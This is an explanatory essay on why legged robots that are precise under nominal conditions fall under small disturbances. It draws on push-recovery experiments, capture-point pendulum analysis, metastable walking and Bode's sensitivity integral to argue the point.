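# Why precise robots fail under small disturbances

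## What counts as a small disturbance, and what an operating envelope is

Legged robots travel on jointed limbs instead of wheels or tracks. They can climb stairs and step over clutter, but they have to keep their balance, which a four-wheeled cart does not. Humanoids, the two-legged kind, have improved quickly over the past decade, and companies now market them as workers for factories and homes. Yet a robot that carries out a rehearsed motion accurately may still fall or stop when a small disturbance, such as a nudge, a slick patch of floor or a late sensor reading, takes it slightly outside the conditions it rehearsed. This fault matters most where robots work among people, as those used by police forces and security firms do.

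In February 2026, humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree performed spins, jumps and backflips at the Spring Festival Gala in Beijing, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). In Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard*, Gordon (2025) had already included kickboxing in a list of filmed robot feats. A month after the gala, Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) quoted two engineers on whether their best-known robots could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. "Not reliably," said Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit. Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, the maker of Atlas, did not think the problem was "totally solved".

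The backflip is much the harder of the two for a person, but for a robot the difference is how much of its surroundings it has to deal with. In Gordon's report, Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, told the audience that a Skild robot skipping down a sidewalk was interacting only with the ground. Pathak sells robots, but this remark played down his own demonstration. The question to Hurst and Kuindersma was also about *any* staircase. Quanta Magazine's guess is that today's humanoids can probably manage a particular staircase, and the engineers attribute much of the remaining gap to weak control of force.

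### The terms

A robot's *nominal conditions* are the ones its makers designed, tuned or trained it for. For a humanoid that carries boxes down a warehouse aisle, they might be a dry, level floor, a box of known weight and an empty aisle. A *disturbance* is anything that makes the robot depart from its planned behaviour, such as a bump from a colleague, a damp patch, a drifting tilt sensor, a command that arrives a tenth of a second late or an instruction nobody foresaw. The *operating envelope* is the whole set of conditions and disturbances under which the robot still delivers the boxes. If it can handle a damp floor or a heavy box but falls when it meets both at once, each condition alone is inside the envelope but the combination is outside it.

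*Precision* is how closely the robot follows its intended motion in nominal conditions, such as how near each foot lands to its planned spot on the empty aisle. *Robustness* is how large and how varied a range of disturbances the robot can take without losing function, such as how hard an elbow can hit it, from any side, and still leave it walking. *Brittleness* is abrupt loss of function from a disturbance no larger than those in ordinary use. A robot is brittle if it walks normally up to the damp patch and then falls over, but not if it slows down on the patch.

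Robots' nominal conditions are often narrow. Chris Matthieu of the camera maker RealSense says in The Straits Times' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask* that most humanoids either have a remote operator or follow "very specific paths and chores". A video is weak evidence of a robot's operating envelope because it may show the one success in a hundred attempts, as Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* points out. Building a robot that does a task once is much easier than building one that does it hundreds of times a day for years, and a dusty factory or a greasy kitchen makes it harder still, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*.

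Nobody can map an envelope completely. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, the report of a study group at IEEE, the engineers' professional body, Prather and Keller (2025) concede that tasks and conditions can combine in more ways than anyone could write tests for. They add that no one has explicitly proven that a humanoid which passes such tests will also do well at real work.

The edge of the envelope is also irregular, so a single number can't fully describe the push a robot can withstand. In *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (2023), Weng, Castillo and colleagues drove a 6.4 kg air-powered ram into the front of a physical Digit robot 36 times as it stepped in place, using three control programs. Under the manufacturer's program, Digit fell when the ram struck at 3.89 metres per second but recovered when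 it struck at 4.23. Under another program, it recovered at 3.214 and fell at 3.216. The testers deliberately did not control which foot was on the ground at impact, which may explain some of this variation, but they did not investigate the cause.

### Precision and robustness are separate measurements

The standard test for industrial arms, ISO 9283, measures accuracy and repeatability, mostly on arms with a fixed base and with accuracies on the order of millimetres. Prather and Keller outline a quite different test for humanoids. Testers push and pull a standing robot on flat, sloping and uneven surfaces and record the largest force it withstands, how far it sways and how long it takes to recover. A good score on one test does not guarantee a good score on the other.

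Bolt, a light two-legged research robot with no arms and with points for feet, shows that a robot can have poor precision but respectable robustness. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*, Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025) commanded it to walk at speeds up to one metre per second in each direction and compared the command with the speed it settled at. When it walked forwards or backwards, its speed drifted considerably from the command, and the drift grew with speed. They then pushed it more than 300 times with a force-measuring stick, harder and harder until it fell. As an example of what it withstood, they cite a one-second push of 4 percent of body weight, equivalent to a steady push of about 27 newtons on a 70 kg person. Bolt also stayed up when someone pulled away the carpet it was walking on, although this was a filmed demonstration,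 not a measured series.

In *Online iLQR-MPC with Whole-Body Control for Robust Humanoid Locomotion*, Li, Ou and colleagues (2026) simulated a Unitree G1 humanoid walking slowly, at 0.1 metres per second. Its typical error was 4 millimetres in the height of its centre of mass and about one degree in forward tilt, though it strayed 23 centimetres from its planned forward position, mostly while starting up. When they pushed its torso for 0.12 seconds at a time, it stayed up under forward pushes of up to 245 newtons, but under pushes from its right only up to 80 newtons. Because these limits differed threefold depending on the direction of the push, the tracking errors alone could not have predicted them.

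### Three meanings of "small"

People who call a disturbance small may mean that its force is small, that disturbances as large are common in ordinary use, or that the same robot can withstand larger ones from another direction. A disturbance can be small in one of these senses but not in the others, and people often switch between them when arguing about fragile robots.

Force is an awkward measure of a disturbance because the force of a blow depends on how long the contact lasts, which depends partly on the robot. Weng and colleagues found that Digit stopped the ram faster under one control program than under another, so they recommend measuring momentum, the ram's mass times its speed at impact. Under the program they rate as the most effective of the three, Digit withstood 26.4 kilogram-metres per second, close to the average of 26.5 reported for straight punches by Olympic boxers. For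 a push, the matching quantity is impulse, or force multiplied by duration. Its unit, the newton-second, is equivalent to the kilogram-metre per second. In simulation, the G1 withstood about 29 newton-seconds in a forward push and about 10 from its weak side. The effect of a push also depends on the robot's weight, so the Bolt experiments express impulse as a share of that weight.

Ten newton-seconds is also the momentum of a 5 kg shoulder bag swinging at two metres per second. A blow like that happens by accident all day in a crowded station, but on a closed test floor it happens only when an engineer arranges it. Similarly, a boxer's punch is routine in a robot boxing match but would be extraordinary in a warehouse. Brittleness depends only on this comparison with ordinary use, so the same robot may be brittle in one workplace and not in another. This comparison is also the hardest to make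 with numbers, because the experiments on Digit, Bolt and the G1 measured what the robots withstood and not how hard passers-by bump into them.

Whether a push counts as small also depends on its direction. The simulated G1's limit was 80 newtons for a push from its right and 175 for one from its left. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to which leg the robot was standing on. The standing leg can directly counteract a push towards it, but when the push is away from that leg, the robot can only respond by quickly changing its footstep. Half a step later, the robot would presumably be weaker against pushes from the other side. The paper's summary gives the limits as 245 newtons forward and 175 sideways, and omits the 80.

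Other walking controllers similarly resist pushes better in some directions than in others. A controller for Atlas in *Imprecise dynamic walking with time-projection control* (2018) recovers from pushes of about 200 newton-seconds forward or backward and about 60 sideways. *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares trained policies in simulation, and all of them resist pushes better along the line of walking than across it. Bolt is an exception, as it withstood pushes on its back and sides better than pushes from the front. The weak direction therefore has to be found for each robot, and a push well below the highest reported figure may still be too strong in that direction.

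### The control loop, and where disturbances enter

A legged robot stays up by repeating a cycle many times a second. Sensors measure joint angles and the body's rotation. Software called the state estimator uses these measurements to infer the robot's tilt, speed and position. A controller compares that estimate with the command and sets what each joint should do next, and the motors carry it out. The feet then press on the ground, the body moves, and the sensors measure the result. On Bolt, a neural network sets new target positions for the joints 50 times a second, while a simpler inner loop pulls each joint towards its target 10,000 times a second, much as a spring and a shock absorber would.

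| Stage | Its job | Disturbances that enter there |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Measure joint angles and body rotation | Noise, a constant offset, a dropped reading |
| State estimator | Infers tilt, speed and position | A wrong guess, for example after a foot slips |
| Controller or policy | Chooses the next joint movements | An odd command, a calculation that finishes late |
| Motors and joints | Produce the movement | Friction, delay |
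| Body and ground | Exchange forces | A push, a slippery patch, an unexpected step |

Weng and colleagues divide this list into internal uncertainties, such as joint friction, delay and sensor noise, and external disturbances, such as a shove. A tester can set the size of the shove but has to accept the internal uncertainties as part of the robot.

One disturbance can also cause another. The planner in the G1 simulation has to produce a new plan every 10 milliseconds. It takes 8.9 milliseconds on average, but single calculations took up to 13.6 during the pushes, so a plan can arrive late when the robot most needs it. Li and colleagues also made the task easier by giving the controller the exact force of each push, which a real robot would have to estimate.

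### Hand-designed controllers and trained policies

Engineers build the controller stage in two main ways. In a hand-designed controller, they write equations for a simplified model of the robot, and a computer solves them as the robot moves. The G1 controller models the robot as a single rigid block on two feet and ignores the momentum of its swinging limbs. It plans 50 milliseconds ahead, searching for foot forces and a next foothold that keep the block upright without making a foot slip. A second layer turns the plan into joint torques. Engineers can trace a failure to a part of the model. For example, Li and colleagues attribute the falls at forces above 245 newtons to the planner's limited ability to slow the body within the steps available.

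A *policy* is a neural network that turns sensor readings into movement commands. Engineers train it by reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, instead of writing its rules themselves. They run the trials in a computer simulation of the robot, the floor and gravity, where falls do no damage and many copies of the robot can practise at once. The training procedure scores the movements the network tries and adjusts the network towards higher scores. For Bolt, Roux and colleagues scored how closely the robot followed the commanded speed and treated collisions, excessive torque and similar problems as grounds for ending an attempt. They then copied the finished network to the real robot without further tuning. The real Bolt did not follow the commanded speed precisely, even though training had rewarded this, and they think the main reason is that it has no sensor for its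 own forward speed.

When the training simulation did not model joint friction accurately, the real Bolt robot collapsed as soon as the researchers ran the policy on it. Their remedy was domain randomization, which means varying the simulated conditions at random during training. Floor friction ranged from 0.4 to 1.5, bumps were up to 2 centimetres high, the robot's parts were up to 20 percent lighter or heavier, and sudden shoves changed its horizontal speed by up to half a metre per second along each axis. Such ranges describe fairly exactly the conditions a policy was trained on, but they do not define its operating envelope, because the policy may fail inside them or cope beyond them. For example, Bolt's policy was never trained on a floor with a friction of 0.2, but that does not mean it would fail on one.

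Kuindersma says training has largely replaced equations for walking at Boston Dynamics, but the two can be combined. One of the three programs in the Digit experiment put a trained planner on top of a hand-designed controller. Weng and colleagues rate an entirely hand-designed program as the most effective, although the manufacturer's program, whose workings are not public, recovered from a slightly harder blow. Each program was tested with only 9 to 14 blows, so the results are weak evidence for preferring either approach.

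### Which machines have to balance

Bipeds, quadrupeds and wheeled patrol robots fail in different ways because only some of them depend on the control loop to stay upright. ISO uses "actively controlled stability" for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Its *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, still a committee draft, lists bipeds, quadrupeds and wheeled balancers as possible examples.

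Cutting the power and locking the joints makes a fixed factory arm safe, but Prather and Keller warn that a humanoid in a locked pose may still topple, and the average current model weighs 66 kg. A quadruped has more margin because it can keep three feet on the ground at a slow walk, though it has to balance actively once it trots. A patrol robot on three or four widely spaced wheels stays upright with the power off. It can still tip at a kerb, but it usually fails by stopping, getting stuck or driving somewhere it should not. A robot that balances on two wheels can fall when it loses power, as a biped can.

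A "crowd-control robot" is usually one that watches, guides or warns people rather than pushing them back, and it may have legs or wheels. The people it manages are also its main source of disturbances. The ISO draft will not settle how such a robot should behave, because it covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control.

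## The mechanics of balance: how large a push a standing robot can absorb

A push starts a standing robot's body moving, and gravity then speeds the body up as it moves away from its support. The robot can stop this motion only by pressing on the ground in the right place. A simple pendulum model shows how large a push the robot can absorb this way, and why that limit depends little on how precisely the robot moves when undisturbed.

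### The support polygon and the zero moment point

A robot's *support polygon* is the area of floor that a rubber band would enclose if stretched around every point where the feet touch the ground. It is the area under the sole when the robot stands on one foot, and includes both soles and the floor between them when it stands on two.

A motionless robot stays up as long as its centre of mass, the average position of its weight, is above this polygon. A moving robot can fall even when its centre of mass is above the polygon, because it may be travelling too fast to stop there.

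The ground presses on the whole sole, but the combined pressure acts like a single force at one point. Engineers call this point the centre of pressure, or the *zero moment point* because the ground's forces don't tend to tip the foot about it. Miomir Vukobratović and Davor Juričić introduced the idea in 1968. A robot moves its zero moment point forward by pressing down with its toes and backward by pressing with its heels. The point can't leave the support polygon, because the ground can only push on a foot, not pull it down.

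Once the zero moment point reaches the toes, pressing harder only lifts the heel. Goswami (1999), in *Postural stability of biped robots and the foot rotation indicator*, defined another point, where the ground force would have to act to keep the foot still. This point can lie outside the support polygon, and the further out it lies, the more strongly the foot tips.

Many humanoid robots, including Honda's, have walked by controlling the zero moment point. Keeping this point away from the foot's edge keeps the foot flat, but a robot with a flat foot may already be moving too fast to stop. Predicting whether it can stop also requires knowing the body's speed.

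### The robot as an upside-down pendulum

In *Capture Point*, Pratt, Carff and colleagues (2006) set out to calculate when and where a pushed robot must step. This is very difficult for a complete humanoid, so they began with the *linear inverted pendulum*, which reduces the robot to a single mass on a weightless leg. The leg changes length to keep the mass at a constant height.

Let x be the horizontal position of the mass, v its speed, h its height, p the position of the zero moment point and g the acceleration due to gravity. The leg has to hold up the robot's weight, and its force points along the line from p to the mass. The horizontal part of that force therefore accelerates the mass as follows:

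acceleration = ω²(x − p), where ω = √(g/h)

The further the mass gets ahead of the zero moment point, the faster it accelerates away. Position and speed can be combined into one quantity, ξ = x + v/ω, which changes at this rate:

rate of change of ξ = v + ω(x − p) = ω(ξ − p)

If the robot places its zero moment point at ξ, the right-hand side is zero and ξ stays where it is. The mass then moves towards ξ and comes to rest above it. ξ is therefore called the *capture point*, the place on the ground where a moving robot has to put its support to come to rest. If the zero moment point is anywhere else, ξ moves away from it, and the gap grows in proportion to e^(ωt).

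Pratt and colleagues reached the same result through a kind of energy balance, ½v² − ½ω²x², with x measured from the foot. If this value is positive, a mass moving towards the foot passes over it and keeps going. If it is negative, the mass stops short and falls back. If it is zero, the mass comes to rest above the foot, which happens when the foot is v/ω ahead of the mass.

The review *Dynamic Walking* (2020) credits Hof with independently developing the idea. He called the point the "extrapolated center of mass". *Grounding the three dimensional divergent component of motion* (Schuller, 2026) lists the pendulum and the capture point among current tools for making humanoids walk and balance.

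### How hard a push the feet can absorb

Suppose a 50 kg robot is standing still with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the middle of its feet, and the front edge of the support polygon is 10 centimetres ahead of that midpoint. With g at 9.81 metres per second squared, ω is √(9.81/0.9), or about 3.3 per second.

A quick shove from behind gives the body a speed v before it has moved noticeably, so the capture point immediately moves forward by v/ω. *Instantaneous Capture Input for Balancing the Variable Height Inverted Pendulum* (2021) states that, in this model, the robot can stop without changing its support only if the capture point is inside the support polygon. Here v/3.3 can be at most 0.10 metres, so v can be at most 0.33 metres per second. Multiplying this speed by the mass of 50 kg gives a largest push of 16.5 newton-seconds.

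That is more than the 10 newton-seconds of a swinging 5 kg shoulder bag, but not a hard push by human standards. McGreavy (2020) describes an experiment in which people standing quietly were pushed at the base of the spine and were free to step. The pushes ranged from 12.1 to 55.5 newton-seconds and averaged 35.9.

The calculation assumes that the push is brief and acts at the height of the centre of mass, so it doesn't spin the body. It also assumes that the robot immediately moves its zero moment point to its toes, which takes a total ankle torque of about 49 newton-metres if the ankles are above the middle of the feet. For a steady push, the limit is a force instead of an impulse. The same robot can lean against about 54 newtons indefinitely, but a larger force will topple it if it lasts long enough.

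Real robots take time to respond. If the zero moment point stays in the middle of the feet for the first 0.1 seconds, the capture point's distance from it grows to 1.39 times its initial value, because e^(0.33) is 1.39. To be within 10 centimetres of the middle when the delay ends, the capture point must start within 7.2 centimetres. The largest push the robot can absorb falls to 11.9 newton-seconds, and a delay of 0.2 seconds would reduce it to 8.5. A late sensor reading can therefore make a robot fall from a push it would normally absorb. Fast-growing errors also tighten the limits on what any feedback controller can achieve.

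Precision matters much less in this example. Suppose the robot's capture point moves up to 1 centimetre from the middle of its feet as it sways in normal standing. In the worst case it has 9 centimetres left and can absorb 14.9 newton-seconds. Cutting the sway to 1 millimetre would raise that to 16.3, a gain of about 1.5 newton-seconds for a tenfold improvement in precision. Removing a delay of 0.1 seconds gains three times as much, although someone watching the robot stand undisturbed might see no difference.

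### What a step adds

The *recoverable set* contains every combination of position and speed from which the robot can return to stable motion. If the example robot never steps, these are the positions x and speeds v for which x + v/ω is within 10 centimetres of the middle of the feet. Leaning 5 centimetres forward uses up half of this margin, as does drifting forward at 0.17 metres per second.

A step moves the support polygon, which lets the robot recover from larger pushes. Pratt and colleagues give a rule for when and where to step. If the capture point is inside the current polygon, the robot can stay where it is. Otherwise, it must step so that the new polygon covers the capture point. If the capture point is beyond the foot's reach, the robot needs at least two steps and may not be able to stop at all.

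*Capturability-based analysis and control of legged locomotion, part 1* (Koolen, de Boer and colleagues, 2012) developed this into a general theory and applied it to three simple models of walking. It measures whether a robot can come to a stop within a given number of steps. For the pendulum, the calculation works backwards from the last foothold. While one foot is in the air, the capture point keeps moving away from the standing foot, so the calculation divides the longest distance the robot can cover by stepping by the factor by which the gap between that foot and the capture point grows during the step.

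Suppose the example robot can place each foot half a metre ahead of the last one and moves its zero moment point to its toes immediately. The largest push then depends on the number of steps and on how long each step takes:

| Steps allowed | Largest push, 0.4 seconds per step | Largest push, 0.3 seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 newton-seconds | 16.5 newton-seconds |
| One | 38.5 | 47.2 |
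| Two | 44.4 | 58.5 |
| Any number | 46.6 | 65.3 |

The first step more than doubles the largest push the robot can absorb, but each later step adds less than the one before. Stepping faster helps more than taking more steps, since a robot that takes one step in 0.3 seconds can absorb a slightly larger push than one that takes any number of steps at 0.4 seconds each.

Pratt and colleagues point out that large feet make up for imprecise steps, because the capture point only has to be somewhere under the sole. This margin for error disappears near the largest push the robot can absorb. After a push of 38.5 newton-seconds, the robot with the slower step has to step the full half metre on time, and even then its capture point is right under its toes.

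### Why the edge is sharp, and why timing matters

A push of 16.3 newton-seconds puts the example robot's capture point about a millimetre inside the front edge of its feet, and a push of 16.7 puts it about a millimetre outside. In both cases the robot isn't allowed to step, and it responds by pressing down with its toes as hard as it can.

Half a second later, the two bodies are about 6 millimetres apart. But the distance from the capture point to the toes keeps growing in both cases, backwards after the weaker push and forwards after the stronger one. After the weaker push, the robot can reduce the pressure on its toes and return to standing upright. Two seconds after the stronger push, the robot's centre of mass in the model is more than a third of a metre beyond its toes, and a real robot would be on the floor. No push in between leaves the robot permanently half fallen, because any error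 in either direction keeps growing. The mechanical source of brittleness is that the robot can recover fully right up to the edge of the recoverable set but falls beyond it.

Digit recovered from one ram blow but fell after another that was barely faster. There may be a sharp limit to the push it can absorb, though its stance may also have differed between the two blows.

Stance changes the limit considerably. Suppose the example robot's feet are 8 centimetres wide, with their centres 20 centimetres apart. When both feet are down and its body is midway between them, the side edge of the polygon is 14 centimetres away, and the robot can absorb a sideways push of 23 newton-seconds without stepping. If it lifts one foot and balances over the other, the edge is only 4 centimetres away and the limit drops to 6.6 newton-seconds. The swinging shoulder bag would then force it to step, although it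 could absorb the same push with both feet down. If the bag pushes the robot towards the outside of the standing foot, the lifted leg has to cross over the standing leg, and the robot falls if it can't do this in time. In normal walking, the body usually stays to the inner side of the standing foot. This leaves more room for a push towards that foot, which fits the simulated G1's greater resistance on that side.

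The effect of a push also depends on when in the step it comes. A forward push of 10 newton-seconds immediately moves the capture point 6 centimetres. If the robot does nothing with its ankles, this error grows to 23 centimetres by the time the foot lands when the push comes at the start of a 0.4-second step, but only to 8 centimetres when it comes 0.1 seconds before landing. However, the robot has time to redirect its foot after an early push and almost none after a late one, so the most dangerous moment depends on how quickly it can react and swing its leg.

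*Omnidirectional Capture Steps* (Missura, 2013) presents a controller for pushes from any direction at any point in the step. It uses formulas from the pendulum model to adjust when and where the foot lands and where the zero moment point is. All three adjustments are needed because one that works early in a step may no longer be possible at the end.

### What the pendulum leaves out

The pendulum model assumes that the foot never slips. A real foot slips if the sideways force divided by the upward force exceeds the coefficient of friction, a measure of grip. Pratt and colleagues include this limit in their analysis. The example robot needs a coefficient of 0.11 to absorb its largest push without stepping. It needs about 0.33 when the foot lands to stop after the largest push that one 0.4-second step can absorb. On a floor with a coefficient of 0.2, it could still absorb 16.5 newton-seconds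 without stepping, but its foot would slide if it tried to recover from 38.5 newton-seconds with that step. A wet patch can therefore remove much of the extra push that stepping lets the robot absorb, without reducing the push it can absorb standing still.

The single mass also has no arms or trunk to swing. People about to fall forward often bend sharply at the waist or windmill their arms, and the reaction slows the rest of the body. Pratt and colleagues represented this by adding a flywheel, a heavy spinning disc, to the pendulum. The robot can then stop with its foot anywhere within a *capture region*, instead of only at a single capture point.

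How much this helps depends on the strength of the motors and how far the body can bend. Suppose the example robot's upper body has a rotational inertia of 3 kilogram square metres, and the robot can turn it through about 57 degrees with a torque of 100 newton-metres. By the formula in *Capture Point*, this adds nearly 4 centimetres to the margin and raises the largest push the robot can absorb without a step from 16.5 to about 23 newton-seconds. But it also triples the coefficient of friction needed, to about 0.34. The robot has to stop the bend before its joints reach their limits, and it has less movement left for a second push until it straightens up.

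*Dynamic Walking* identifies the constant height of the mass as the pendulum model's biggest restriction. A robot on stairs or rubble has to raise and lower its body. Caron (2018), in *Capturability-based Pattern Generation*, extended the analysis to a pendulum of varying height and used it to make a simulated robot walk over uneven ground, with calculations fast enough for real-time control. This helps when the robot knows the shape of the ground, but an unexpected dip still makes the foot land late. A delay of 0.05 seconds increases the distance between the capture point and the zero moment point by another 18 percent.

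Finally, the model assumes that the joints can do whatever the calculation requires. If a weak hip motor limits the example robot's steps to 30 centimetres instead of 50, the largest push for one 0.4-second step falls from 38.5 to 29.7 newton-seconds. *Stability Region Based Analysis of Walking and Push Recovery Control* (2021) instead uses the equations for the whole robot, including its joint limits, motor limits and contact with the ground. It maps the states in which the robot can balance on one foot, balance on two, or complete a step, but only for motion forwards, backwards, up and down. Such maps are harder to produce than a one-line formula. *Quadruped Capturability and Push Recovery via a Switched-Systems Characterization of Dynamic Balance* (2022), which extends the theory to four-legged robots, describes capture points for general legged models as very challenging to compute.

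The figure of 16.5 newton-seconds is therefore an estimate for a robot that uses only its ankles. A real robot of the same size may absorb a larger push by bending or stepping, or only a smaller one because of delay, weak motors or a poor estimate of its own speed. An error of 0.05 metres per second in the speed estimate misplaces the capture point by 1.5 centimetres.

### Falls without any large push

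A robot can also fall when no single disturbance is large enough to topple it. Every step introduces small errors from bumps in the floor, sensor noise and joints that do not move exactly as commanded. The robot usually corrects these errors before they build up, but occasionally several in a row push it in the same direction and out of the recoverable set.

In *Metastable Walking Machines*, Byl and Tedrake (2009) argue that walking should be understood as metastable, a term from physics for a state that lasts a long time but not forever, like a ball resting in a shallow dip on a shaking table. They studied very simple walkers on randomly uneven ground, including one with two stiff legs like a drawing compass. In their analysis, each step leads at random to one of many possible next states, one of which is a fall from which the walker does not recover. The natural measure of stability is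 then the average time until the first fall, rather than whether the gait is stable or not. They also designed a controller to make that time as long as possible and compared it with one designed without randomness. They concluded that designers should account for random disturbances from the start.

A robot is certain to fall eventually only if disturbances can, however rarely, add up to more than it can correct. It might never fall if every disturbance stayed below a fixed limit and it could always cancel each one before the next, but no one can guarantee such a limit outdoors.

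Even a low risk of falling adds up over distance. Suppose a robot takes half-metre steps and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling at each one. A half marathon is 21.1 kilometres, or about 42,200 steps, so the chance of finishing without a fall is 0.9999^42,200, or about 1.5 percent. If someone stood the robot up after each fall, it would fall about four times per run on average. For half of all runs to finish without a fall, the risk would have to drop to about 1 in 61,000 per step.

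This calculation assumes that the risk is the same at every step and that one step does not affect the next. Real risk probably varies, since motors heat up, batteries run down and some stretches of road are worse than others. Whether a robot finishes a half marathon is therefore only rough evidence of its risk per step.

Short demonstrations are even weaker evidence. A robot with the same 1 in 10,000 risk of falling at each step would complete a 100-step walk across a stage 99 times out of 100, and the audience could not tell it from a robot that never falls. Testers would need to see about 30,000 steps in a row without a fall, or 15 kilometres of walking, to be reasonably confident that the risk was below 1 in 10,000. A robot with exactly that risk would still pass this test about one time in twenty.

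## Feedback theory: what precise control costs in robustness

A balancing robot has to correct small errors before they grow, but its control loop can't shrink every kind of error. Tuning the loop to suppress slow disturbances makes it amplify some faster ones, by an amount that depends on how quickly the robot tips over and how quickly its sensors and motors respond. Control theory gives exact rules for this trade-off in simple machines.

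### The sensitivity function

Engineers treat a disturbance as a mixture of oscillations at different frequencies, measured in radians per second (6.3 radians per second is about one cycle per second). A person leaning on the robot is a very slow oscillation, and a rattling floor is a fast one.

The *sensitivity function*, S, is the factor by which the control loop multiplies a disturbance at each frequency. Suppose a disturbance would by itself add a sway of 1 centimetre. If the size of S at that frequency is 0.2, 2 millimetres of sway remain, and if it is 2, the sway grows to 2 centimetres. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, gives the formula:

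S = 1/(1 + L)

L describes what happens to an error in one trip around the loop. To measure it, an engineer could cut the loop, feed in a rhythmic error of size 1 and record the correction that comes back through the controller, motors, body and sensors. If the correction is nine times as large as the error and in time with it, L is 9 and S is 0.1. If the correction comes back half a cycle late, it pushes the body further in the direction the body is already moving. If that late correction is also the same size as the error, L is −1, the formula for S divides by zero, and the robot keeps swaying even without a disturbance.

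A loop is safer the further L stays from −1. The shortest distance between L and −1 over all frequencies is 1 divided by the peak of S, so a peak of 2 means a distance of 0.5.

S also gives the robot's error in following a command. A loop with a small S at low frequencies therefore follows slow commands precisely and resists slow pushes.

### Bode's integral

The American engineer Hendrik Bode found that S can't be small at every frequency. For a system that is unstable without control, his result takes this form:

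∫ ln|S(f)| df = πr, summed over all frequencies f from zero to infinity

Here r is the rate at which an error grows if the controller does nothing. A system with several unstable motions has several such rates, and the formula uses their sum. The example robot from the pendulum model has only one, 3.3 per second.

The logarithm puts suppression and amplification on the same scale. Halving a disturbance counts as −0.69, doubling it counts as +0.69, and leaving it unchanged counts as zero. For a machine that is stable by itself, the total over all frequencies is zero, so suppression in one range requires equal amplification in another. For an unstable machine, the total is positive, so amplification outweighs suppression. The example robot's total is π × 3.3, or about 10.4, with any controller its engineers choose.

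Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, the printed version of a 1989 lecture, compares this total to dirt and the control engineer to a ditch digger, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it. Others call the result the waterbed effect, and *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) describes it as "no free lunch".

Stein argues that no real machine can spread the amplification over an unlimited range of frequencies. Spreading a total of 10.4 evenly up to 1,000 radians per second would amplify each disturbance by only 1 percent, but the loop would have to respond exactly as designed over that whole range. No real machine does, because its structure flexes, its motors lag and its computer takes readings only at intervals. Stein calls the highest frequency at which the loop still behaves as designed the *available bandwidth*.

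### The lowest possible peak

If S is 1 beyond the available bandwidth B, the whole total has to fit below B. Spreading it evenly gives the lowest possible peak:

lowest peak = e^(πr/B)

If the example robot's motors and sensors are usable up to 20 radians per second, or about three cycles per second, the exponent is 10.4/20 and the peak is at least about 1.7. If they are usable only up to 10 radians per second, the peak is at least about 2.8.

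An even spread leaves S above 1 at every usable frequency, so the robot doesn't suppress any disturbances. Stein therefore uses a more realistic shape, in which S starts at zero, rises in proportion to frequency up to a frequency F, and then stays flat up to B. The lowest possible peak is then e^((πr + F)/B). The table uses an F of 3 radians per second.

| Usable up to (rad/s) | Lowest peak, nothing suppressed | Distance from instability | Lowest peak, slow disturbances suppressed | Distance from instability |
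|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.82 | 0.35 | 3.81 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 1.68 | 0.60 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| 33 | 1.37 | 0.73 | 1.50 | 0.67 |

Grauer gives 0.5 to 0.75 as the usual recommendation for this distance in aerospace. The robot with 20 radians per second of bandwidth can just reach that range while suppressing slow disturbances, but the one with 10 can't reach it at all. The last row follows Stein's rule of thumb that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable rate.

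The distance limits how wrong the engineers' model can safely be. By the inequalities in Grauer's paper, a loop with a peak of 1.7 is guaranteed to stay stable if the motors are up to 2.4 times as strong as modelled, or up to 37 percent weaker. With a peak of 2.8, the guarantee covers motors only up to 1.6 times as strong or 26 percent weaker. Amplification also moves the robot closer to the edge of its feet. At the worst frequency, a sway of 3 centimetres becomes 5 centimetres in the robot with the lower peak and more than 8 in the other, and the example robot's feet extend only 10 centimetres forward from their middle.

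Small robots are harder to balance by this measure, just as a pencil is harder than a broomstick to balance on a fingertip. A robot with its centre of mass 0.3 metres up has an unstable rate of 5.7 per second, and with an available bandwidth of 20 radians per second its peak can't be below about 2.5. Stein estimates that people balancing a stick by hand have an available bandwidth of 10 to 15 radians per second, and that the task gets much harder with sticks shorter than about 45 centimetres.

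### How far to trust the bound

Stein tested his formula on the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that was too unstable to fly for long without automatic control. Its unstable rate was 6 per second, and he put its available bandwidth at 40 radians per second. For these values, the formula gives a lowest peak of about 1.75. Military rules required the loop to remain stable even if corrections lagged by up to a further 45 degrees, an eighth of a cycle. Several design teams failed to meet this requirement. The aircraft flew under a special exemption with a margin of about 35 degrees and completed 374 test flights without incident, so a thin margin doesn't mean a machine will fail.

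Grauer, who works at NASA, checked the analysis against detailed models of the aircraft. He confirmed the figure of 40 but not Stein's explanation, which blamed the flexing of the airframe and the computer's sampling rate and treated available bandwidth as a fixed property of the hardware. Grauer traced the limit to an actuator that slowed down at about 20 radians per second. A filter in the control program partly made up for the actuator's lag and raised the top of the usable range from about 25 to 40. In the worst of his six models the peak of S was 2.7, while Stein's formula gives about 1.6. He concludes that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design. The example robot's figures of 1.7 and 2.8 are no more exact, because they depend on an assumption about where its usable range ends.

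Bode's result also assumes a linear system, in which doubling the disturbance doubles the response, with one measurement and one control action, although theorists have extended it to systems with several of each. The loop's response must fall off fast enough at high frequencies. An ideal ankle that moved the zero moment point instantly would not meet this condition and could balance the pendulum without amplifying any disturbance, but with any lag in the motor, the result applies again.

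A faster computer helps only up to a point. Mohtadi's *Bode's integral theorem for discrete-time systems* derives equivalent rules for digital controllers and finds that, above a certain sampling rate, sampling faster improves performance very little.

### An optimal controller with no guaranteed margin

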